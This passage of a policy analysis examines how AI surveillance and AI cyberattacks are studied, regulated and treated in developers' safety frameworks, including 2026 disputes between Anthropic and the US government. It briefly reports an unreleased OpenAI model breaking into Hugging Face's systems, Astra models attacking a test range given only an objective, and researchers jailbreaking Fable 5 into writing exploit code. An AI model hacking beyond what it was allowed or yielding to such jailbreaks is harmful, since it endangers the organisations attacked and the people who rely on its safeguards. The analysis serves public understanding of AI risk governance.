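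This alone doesn't prove that protests caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a bigger police budget. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. Unrest they could attribute to the weather was also followed by more purchases.

The economists used the weather again to test whether face recognition deters protest. They found that weather that reliably brings out more protesters produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than in places that had bought less.

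The evidence for the second result is weaker than for the first, because no outside factor like the weather determined which places had bought the technology. A local government that buys face recognition may also hire more police or arrest more organisers, and those measures could explain part of the effect. The records of unrest come from news reports, so if stricter local governments also keep protests out of the news, unrest would appear to fall more than it did. The data also end before November 2022. Protests against covid restrictions spread through many Chinese cities that month despite the cameras, so face recognition may discourage small local protests but be unable to stop a large national one.

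The contracts also helped the companies that won them, which went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers and became more likely to export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same group, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern for AI from the United States.

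Countries that imported the Chinese technology also tended to become less democratic at about the same time. But a government that has already decided to crack down would probably buy cameras to do it, so the imports may be a result of the decline rather than its cause. The study of protests used the weather to separate cause from effect, but this study has nothing similar.

The first edition of the Carnegie Endowment's AI Global Surveillance Index, by Steven Feldstein in 2019, found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, including 64 that used face recognition. The 2022 edition covers 179 countries and adds social media surveillance. The index counts a country the same way whether it has a trial project in one city or monitors its whole population, and whether or not courts supervise the system. It therefore shows how widely the technology has spread, but not how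 intensively governments use it or how it affects people. A contract also doesn't guarantee a working system, as Russia's unfinished protest-forecasting program shows.

All of these studies concern cameras, face recognition and similar systems, and they would be difficult to repeat for language models. A city that buys a camera network has to publish a tender or at least sign a contract, and researchers can collect those records years later. The police academy student who picked ten citizens for "control" needed only a Claude account. Field evidence can therefore show that officials use language models and for which tasks, but nobody has yet measured whether this use leads to more arrests or fewer protests.

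### Self-censorship

Schneier on Security argues that AI surveillance will make people more conformist, and that further elements, such as personalised enforcement or uncertainty about the rules, each add to the effect. The article gives historical examples but no measurements. Most studies that measure self-censorship concern surveillance in general.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) tracked visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The articles were chosen from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Visits fell suddenly after the revelations. The timing suggests that fear of surveillance was the cause, but interest in terrorism also rises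 and falls with the news, and the study can't completely separate the two effects.

For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes, after reminding a randomly chosen group of them that the government monitors the internet. Among people who had seen the reminder and thought such monitoring was justified, those who believed most Americans disagreed with them about the strikes were less willing to give their opinion. Random assignment makes this good evidence that awareness of surveillance can silence people. But the study only measured what people said they would do, a few minutes after the reminder, so it doesn't show how they behave over years.

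Neither study shows that AI makes people censor themselves more than older methods did. In Xu's experiment with Chinese students, digital surveillance damaged trust less than human informers did, so people may find a machine less threatening than an informer. A language model that can interpret irony and coded language could change this, because it would flag remarks that used to be safe.

### Wrongful arrests

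Individual cases can show what caused a harm more clearly than most statistics. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches. Face recognition software had matched a blurred image from a shop's security camera with his old driving licence photo, and the police had no other reason to suspect him. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody before it became clear that he was the wrong man.

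The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight such arrests in the United States. In several of them, police acted on the software's mistake without taking basic steps such as checking an alibi.

Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches with its program alone. Dividing the eight wrongful arrests by that number would not give an error rate. Police often don't tell suspects that they used face recognition, so most people wrongly arrested because of it would have no way to find out. Many searches also return no useful match and could never have led to an arrest.

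*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares more than 1,000 American cities. The gap between the arrest rates of Black and white people was larger where the police used face recognition. This fits the differences in accuracy that NIST has found. However, police forces that adopt the technology may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the comparison doesn't establish that face recognition widened the gap.

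### Why nobody publishes a count

The public catalogue of software flaws exists because several groups benefit from it. Researchers get credit for what they find, software makers learn what to repair, and customers learn which fixes to install. Anyone with a copy of the program can check an entry. A similar catalogue of surveillance would have few willing contributors. Operators usually want secrecy, targets seldom know they are being watched, and an entry detailed enough to check could expose the target again.

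Surveillance also has no obvious unit to count. The Xinjiang platform could be one entry, or one for each of the millions of people in it. If every system counts once, as in the DHS inventory, a pilot project counts as much as a national database. Counting searches instead could make a police force that looks for missing children appear worse than a government that keeps a short list of dissidents. And since much surveillance is legal, people would disagree about which entries described a harm, whereas hardly anyone disputes that a security hole in a web browser is a flaw.

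A narrower count is possible where the law requires records. Every year the American courts publish a Wiretap Report, which gives the number of wiretaps judges authorised, what they cost, how many of the intercepted conversations were incriminating and how many arrests followed. The courts can compile it because investigators have to ask a judge for each wiretap. A similar report on face recognition could list searches, matches, arrests and mistakes, but an officer who uses a phone to run face recognition on someone in the street generally doesn't have to ask anyone for permission.

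## What safety frameworks and laws cover

A frontier safety framework commits a developer to testing for certain dangers, so a danger missing from it can go untested. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the risks listed in twelve companies' frameworks. Eleven list cyberattacks or malware, and none lists surveillance. Developers mostly deal with surveillance in their usage policies, the rules customers agree to follow, while governments regulate it through separate laws.

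### Thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. It reaches "Critical" if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a broad goal.

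For a model rated High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release. For one rated Critical, it needs them during development too, partly because a model that good at hacking could attack OpenAI's own systems. The framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be enough.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, when it found that its Astra model might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for all work on Astra and extended its monitoring to everything the model did with tools. It estimates that monitoring increases the computing power a workload needs by about 20%. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new requirements, but some training continued. Outsiders can't easily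 judge whether this honoured the promise to halt, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These delays can't be attributed to the threshold alone, since another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 still had sections on the same three risks, which don't include surveillance.

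Other developers define their cyber thresholds differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several of them.

| Developer | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
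| Meta, first threshold | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, automatically |
| Meta, second threshold | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them |
| Meta, third threshold | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams |

Meta's first threshold is the easiest to test, because testers can use a cyber range to check whether a model gets into a network. Google DeepMind's is harder to test, because someone has to estimate how much extra harm attackers would do with the model. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for a model and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

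Most of the frameworks contain some version of two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it carries out whole attacks by itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members haven't agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as good security. It also notes that the frameworks generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded attackers, although these attackers could do the most harm. A similar threshold for surveillance would leave a bigger gap, because the largest operators of surveillance are states that already have the expertise and mainly gain speed and scale from AI.

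### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has strong cyber safeguards, but its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company covers other concerns in its usage policy and its research on social effects, and additional legal requirements in separate documents.

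Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with a California law. The framework covers cyberattacks in two tiers. In the lower tier, a model can help people use known methods of attack, and in the higher tier, it can carry out complete operations on its own.

The breach of Mexican government systems, which a person directed throughout, is an example of the lower tier. The Astra models' attacks on AISI's Zero Energy range, which needed only an objective, are examples of the higher tier. The tiers call for different safeguards because the developer has many chances to notice an attacker who needs help at every step, but very few to notice one who can start an attack with a single instruction. At the higher tier, the developer has to rely more on controlling who can use the model and monitoring what the model does.

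Anthropic's arrangement suggests that laws affect what companies put in their frameworks. Anthropic might address cyberattacks even without the law, since an earlier version of its scaling policy listed cyber operations. But a law that names a risk may require a company to cover it even if the company's voluntary policy omits it. Neither of these two documents covers surveillance.

Anthropic's voluntary policy also binds it less than earlier versions did. The company used to promise to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Adding surveillance to the policy would require Anthropic to analyse the risk in public, but wouldn't necessarily stop it from releasing a model.

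### Safety cases

When a model reaches one of the thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company has to prepare a safety case before it releases the model to the public. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Arthur Goemans, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for such arguments and uses cyberattacks as its worked example.

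They argue that a model is safe because it can't do what an attacker would need. The developer first lists the ways the model could contribute to serious harm, specifying the attacker, the target and the method. For each one, the developer identifies the tasks the model would have to perform and designs easier test tasks. If the model fails these even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it, the developer can conclude that it would fail the real tasks too.

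The argument can fail if the developer overlooks a method of attack, if the test tasks are harder than the real ones, or if the testers don't try hard enough. Booz Allen's finding that a cheap harness closed most of the gap between models shows how easily testers could make this last mistake. The argument also stops working once a model is capable enough. After the Astra models broke into Zero Energy, OpenAI could no longer claim that the models were unable to attack a company network, so it had to argue that its safeguards would prevent misuse.

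There is no comparable established template for surveillance. A developer couldn't argue that its model lacks the necessary skills, because current models can summarise messages, compare profiles and write dossiers. It would have to argue that its safeguards stop people from using these skills for surveillance, and the tests described earlier provide little evidence for that. A narrower argument might work, such as that the model can't identify anonymous people who have published little about themselves.

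### Surveillance in usage policies

Developers' rules on surveillance are often specific. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and using Claude for face recognition or predictive policing. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit face recognition databases built without consent, social scoring, and real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. Google's rules for generative AI prohibit tracking or monitoring people without consent. These policies also prohibit malicious hacking, so usage rules cover both risks, but only cyberattacks also have a threshold.

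A threshold requires the developer to test a model and, if necessary, improve its safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. Developers mostly enforce usage rules after release, when they notice that a customer has broken one. The religious affairs office in China that used Claude to compile thousands of dossiers a month was breaking Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic banned it only after it had compiled them.

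The division isn't complete, because developers also test models against some usage rules before release. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 included surveillance, but the company had set no surveillance score at which it would have to delay the model or strengthen its protections. A developer has to respond, at least formally, when a model crosses a cyber threshold, but if a model gets worse at handling surveillance requests, as Mythos 5.1 did in one test, the developer can accept the change.

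Usage rules can also have exceptions for governments. Since June 2024, Anthropic has said that its contracts with selected government agencies can relax some restrictions, for example to allow foreign intelligence analysis. At that time it kept its ban on domestic surveillance, which protects a country's own residents but not the foreigners its agencies watch. OpenAI allows intelligence and national security work only with its review and approval. Google allows exceptions when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

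These exceptions may be justified, since intelligence agencies also look for terrorists and foreign hackers. But the public can't easily check how a company applies them, because most of the contracts are confidential. Cyber rules can have similar exceptions, and Anthropic already gives vetted security professionals a less restricted model. But a cyber threshold at least requires the company to find out what a model can do before deciding who may use it.

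Companies can also drop their own rules. In 2018 Google promised not to build technology for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", but it removed this promise from its AI Principles in February 2025. The new principles refer more generally to international law and human rights. Google says its safety framework complements these principles and its other practices, which are meant to address the risks the framework leaves out.

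### Laws for the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories developing the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Surveillance could count as one of these, but each company decides whether to include it.

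The code requires a company to define measurable levels for every risk it identifies, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached, according to the text reproduced by METR. OpenAI has signed the code, but Astra has already reached Critical, the highest cyber level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore needs to add a higher level to either that framework or the document it uses to comply with the code.

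California's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. A promise that used to be voluntary therefore becomes one that the state can enforce. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

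- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Surveillance doesn't appear in this definition, which also leaves out many cyberattacks. The 2025 espionage campaign, for example, probably had too much human oversight to count. The definition is also limited to single incidents, so it excludes harm that adds up over many attacks. If criminals used a model to attack 1,000 companies and each lost $5 million, the total damage would be $5 billion, but each attack would fall far below the threshold. The campaign would reach it only if the state treated all the attacks as one incident.

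The California law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion makes little difference to surveillance now, because the definition doesn't cover surveillance anyway. But if the legislature added surveillance to the definition and kept the exclusion, the law still wouldn't cover lawful monitoring by federal agencies.

The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to the California law, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with annual revenue over $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Act focuses on the same kinds of catastrophe as the California law, so the amendments did not add surveillance.

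These laws resemble company frameworks partly because lawmakers modelled them on the frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies now also write compliance documents around the risks that the laws name, so an omission from the early frameworks can persist without anyone reconsidering whether it was justified. Lawmakers may also have left out surveillance deliberately, because other laws already regulate it.

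### Laws on surveillance itself

The EU AI Act also regulates surveillance directly, through bans that have applied since February 2025. It prohibits building face recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its database. It also bans certain kinds of social scoring, most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and using biometric data such as faces to infer someone's politics, religion or sexual orientation.

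The best-known ban covers real-time face recognition and similar biometric identification by police in public places. Police may still use it for three purposes: to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life; and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. The member state must first pass a law that allows such uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

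Under these rules, EU police couldn't lawfully identify someone the way the Moscow metro's system identified Nikolay Glukhin after his one-man protest. But the ban doesn't cover later searches of recorded images, which the Act treats as high-risk and subjects to conditions. In March 2025, Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, which could include Pride marches. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argued that this would break the Act. The argument depends partly on how quickly a system must identify people to count as "real-time".

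The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for uses such as policing and employee monitoring, but the proposal didn't loosen the bans.

Two other limits matter more for language models. First, several of the Act's bans concern biometric data, which doesn't include ordinary writing. The ban that may apply when an agency guesses people's politics from their faces doesn't cover using a model to infer them from comments about football or cooking. EU data protection law does restrict the processing of political opinions, but with exceptions, including one for information that people have clearly made public themselves.

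The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. EU data protection law doesn't cover national security either. The AI Act still applies to police investigating crime, so intelligence services can use some tools that police can't. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and human rights also doesn't require countries to apply it to their national security activities. Human rights courts can still review these activities, as the European Court of Human Rights did with the UK's bulk interception, but its ruling came years after the programme began.

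### Export controls

When a government uses surveillance against its own people, other countries can at least refuse to sell it the technology. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, extended those controls to equipment for monitoring internet traffic and software for secretly breaking into devices. The software control addresses hacking as well as surveillance. Security researchers objected that it could also stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 the group added exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

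The EU's 2021 export rules require exporters to get permission to sell surveillance technology that isn't on any control list if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. But the rule applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose language model isn't designed for that, and the operator of a visible camera network could argue that its system isn't covert.

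The United States mainly restricts exports to particular buyers. In October 2019 the Commerce Department limited exports to police agencies in Xinjiang and to Chinese companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime because of repression in Xinjiang. In 2024 it also proposed controls on face recognition systems designed for mass surveillance.

Export controls work best on equipment that somebody has to ship or license. They generally don't cover software that anyone can download, which includes many open-weight models. The developers of the "Qianyue" monitoring program, for example, could download Meta's American-made model for free. Export controls also do nothing to stop a country from using its own technology to surveil its own people.

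### Whether frameworks should include surveillance

The best argument for leaving surveillance out of safety frameworks is that capability thresholds suit harms that are sudden, measurable and very large. Surveillance usually causes harm gradually, and how much harm it does depends on who uses the results. Judges applying privacy and human rights law can take this into account because they can examine a particular system's purpose and who authorised it, information that a company doesn't have when it tests a model before release.

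OpenAI has published the five criteria a risk must meet for the company to track it, so this argument can be tested.

| Criterion | AI-enabled cyberattacks | AI-enabled surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| There is a plausible path to severe harm | Yes, for example through attacks on infrastructure | Yes, for example through mass detention, if that counts as severe |
| Tests can track the danger | Yes, up to a point | Partly, for tasks such as deanonymisation |
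| The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | In the worst scenarios | Unclear, because the definition doesn't mention loss of liberty |
| Tools from 2021 couldn't produce it at the same scale or cost, or for the same actor | Yes, for automated attacks | Often, because AI replaces many analysts |
| The harm is immediate or impossible to undo | Often | Often impossible to undo |

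Surveillance fits the criteria better than the argument suggests, because irreversible harm meets the last one even if it develops slowly. The main obstacle is the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's definition includes deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, but it isn't clear whether it covers the detention of more than 15,000 people in Xinjiang in a single week. The definition reflects a choice about which harms matter rather than any technical difficulty in testing.

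The definition is also hard for cyberattacks to meet. The Frontier Model Forum cites the 2017 NotPetya attack as a historical example of a catastrophe, but White House officials estimated its damage at about $10 billion, far below the hundreds of billions in the definition. OpenAI includes cyberattacks because of what they could plausibly do in future. Applying the same standard to surveillance would mean considering what a government could do with a much more capable version of the Xinjiang platform, as well as what chatbots have done so far.

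Developers disagree about whether gradual harms belong in a framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't meet the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society would have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that OpenAI should still track it. Google's framework and the EU code both include harmful manipulation, and Meta's threshold for fraud and scams covers damage that builds up across many victims. A threshold can therefore cover more than a single disaster, though these examples don't show that such thresholds work well.

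A surveillance threshold could be based on cost, like the tenfold rule that Bankston and Soltani proposed for the courts. A developer could pay investigators to identify consenting volunteers, or to sort a large collection of invented messages, with and without the model. If the model cut the cost per correct answer to a tenth, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards before release. This test would measure throughput uplift, which is what states gain most from AI, without requiring the developer to guess a user's motives.

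Even a small open-weight model might immediately cross a surveillance threshold based on ordinary tasks such as summarising messages, and a developer can't use a threshold that every model has passed to judge which model is more dangerous. The threshold would have to cover harder tasks, such as identifying people who have tried to hide, or running a whole investigation without supervision. Even then, Google's framework lets the company consider whether other available models are equally capable and have weaker protections. With surveillance, a developer could almost always point to an open-weight model and conclude that its own release adds little risk.

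The claim that other laws already deal with surveillance is convincing for shops and employers in the EU, which have to comply with both the AI Act and data protection law. It is much less convincing for intelligence agencies, because both laws exclude national security. It fails for people whose own government runs the surveillance and controls the courts. They may be protected only by export controls and the AI developer's own rules, which do little about open-weight models.

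## Two US government interventions in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice intervened over the limits Anthropic sets on the use of its models. In February it punished the company for refusing to lift a limit on surveillance. In June it restricted a new model because it thought the safeguards against cyberattacks were too weak.

### The Defense Department's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department,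 which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't change or switch off a model after delivering it, and although the government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, the software couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't see the Department's prompts or their scores, so it couldn't check whether the Department kept its promise on surveillance.

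In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, the government buys records without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this. Amodei supported lawful intelligence work against foreign targets, so the limit protected only Americans.

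The Department held that elected officials and the military, not companies, decide how to use the technology within the law. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the Department had "no interest" in using AI for it. But the Department doesn't count buying commercial data as mass surveillance, so both sides could condemn mass surveillance and still disagree about whether Claude could analyse location records the Department had bought.

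*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, also makes a practical argument that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a vital tool will work. A senior official, Emil Michael, told the court that Anthropic had once suggested the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Few commanders would accept having to make such a call during an operation. The objection has less force for mass domestic surveillance, where there would usually be time to ask a judge.

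### The penalties

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it.

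Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business. The formal letter that followed in March covered only the use of Claude in Defense Department contracts, as Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

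Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its main agreement with the Department was worth at most $200 million over two years. A company might stand by its principles if that only meant losing a customer, but few could afford a penalty at least ten times the value of the contract.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Department on 27 February and published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but limits surveillance, autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes automated decisions. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but didn't mention data the government buys.

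After public criticism, OpenAI and the Department agreed on stricter wording that bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on these changes but not yet formally signed them.

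As written, this is close to the surveillance limit Anthropic wanted. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may allow an agency to analyse Americans' data that it collects while looking for foreigners. The new clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could interpret as permitting whatever the law already permits. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's changing explanations raised further questions about how far the company would go along with the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, thought the new wording addressed the gaps, but that people should not have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies for their safety.

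OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic was to notice a violation because it runs the models in the cloud and can apply its own classifiers. However, surveillance requests can look like ordinary office work. If OpenAI found a violation, it could end the contract, but after what happened to Anthropic it would have good reason to hesitate.

### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

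The court didn't believe that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the NSA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, the company's most capable for hacking, while the government was treating Anthropic as a security risk.

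The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a broader procurement law from 2018. Its 2–1 ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model already in use. The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In the majority's view, the law covers such a risk even if the company's motives are good.

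Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant the law to cover deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unlimited power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

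Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about millions of Americans. Even the California ruling leaves the Department free to choose its suppliers. Anthropic could therefore win every appeal and still have no right to keep both its limit on surveillance and its contract.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reports that it would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

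The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards in the same way.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded. It concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution, and not to the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous.

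Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right way to measure the uplift from what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it doesn't measure what a more persistent attacker might have obtained with a better version of the technique. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on the day of the release, Xander Davies of AISI described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one. The government had a reasonable basis for concern, but Anthropic said officials had presented their evidence verbally, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the concern justified a worldwide shutdown.

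Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks nearly all uses of Amazon's technique but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The government let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

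It is unclear how much safer this made the public. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have mattered less than the promises of early testing and faster reporting, which also apply to future models. Meanwhile, defenders went without Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

Export controls were also a poor tool for this problem. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team lost access. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process set by law.

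According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI complied but said such requests should not become a normal part of releasing models.

### Companies and governments as enforcers

In the Fable 5 case, the government checked a company's judgement of its own product. Anthropic would lose money while the model was unavailable, so it had a reason to consider the flaw minor. The government had a reason to be strict, because foreign hackers target government networks. It could also get results quickly, because it had legal power over the company and a particular safeguard to ask for.

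In the surveillance dispute, the company tried to limit the government but had much less power to do so, because the Department could hide its use of the model, turn to a competitor and punish the company for refusing. This suggests that governments can help enforce limits on cyberattacks by outsiders, while companies have little power to enforce limits on surveillance by the state. The government would not have the same conflict of interest when the surveillance is by a stalker or a private employer, so it could enforce limits there much as it does with criminal hacking.

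Here too, who uses the model matters more than whether they use it for surveillance or hacking. Anthropic's terms for the Department already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the two sides did not dispute them. If the company had prohibited them, the Department would probably have objected just as strongly, because governments want to carry out their own cyberattacks as well as stop other people's.

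Two cases involving the same company and the same administration can't rule out other explanations. Officials may have disliked Anthropic, which would be consistent with the California court's finding of retaliation. But the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that the concern about hacking was at least partly genuine. Officials may also have wanted control over how people use powerful models, which could explain why they sought to remove a limit in February and add one in June.

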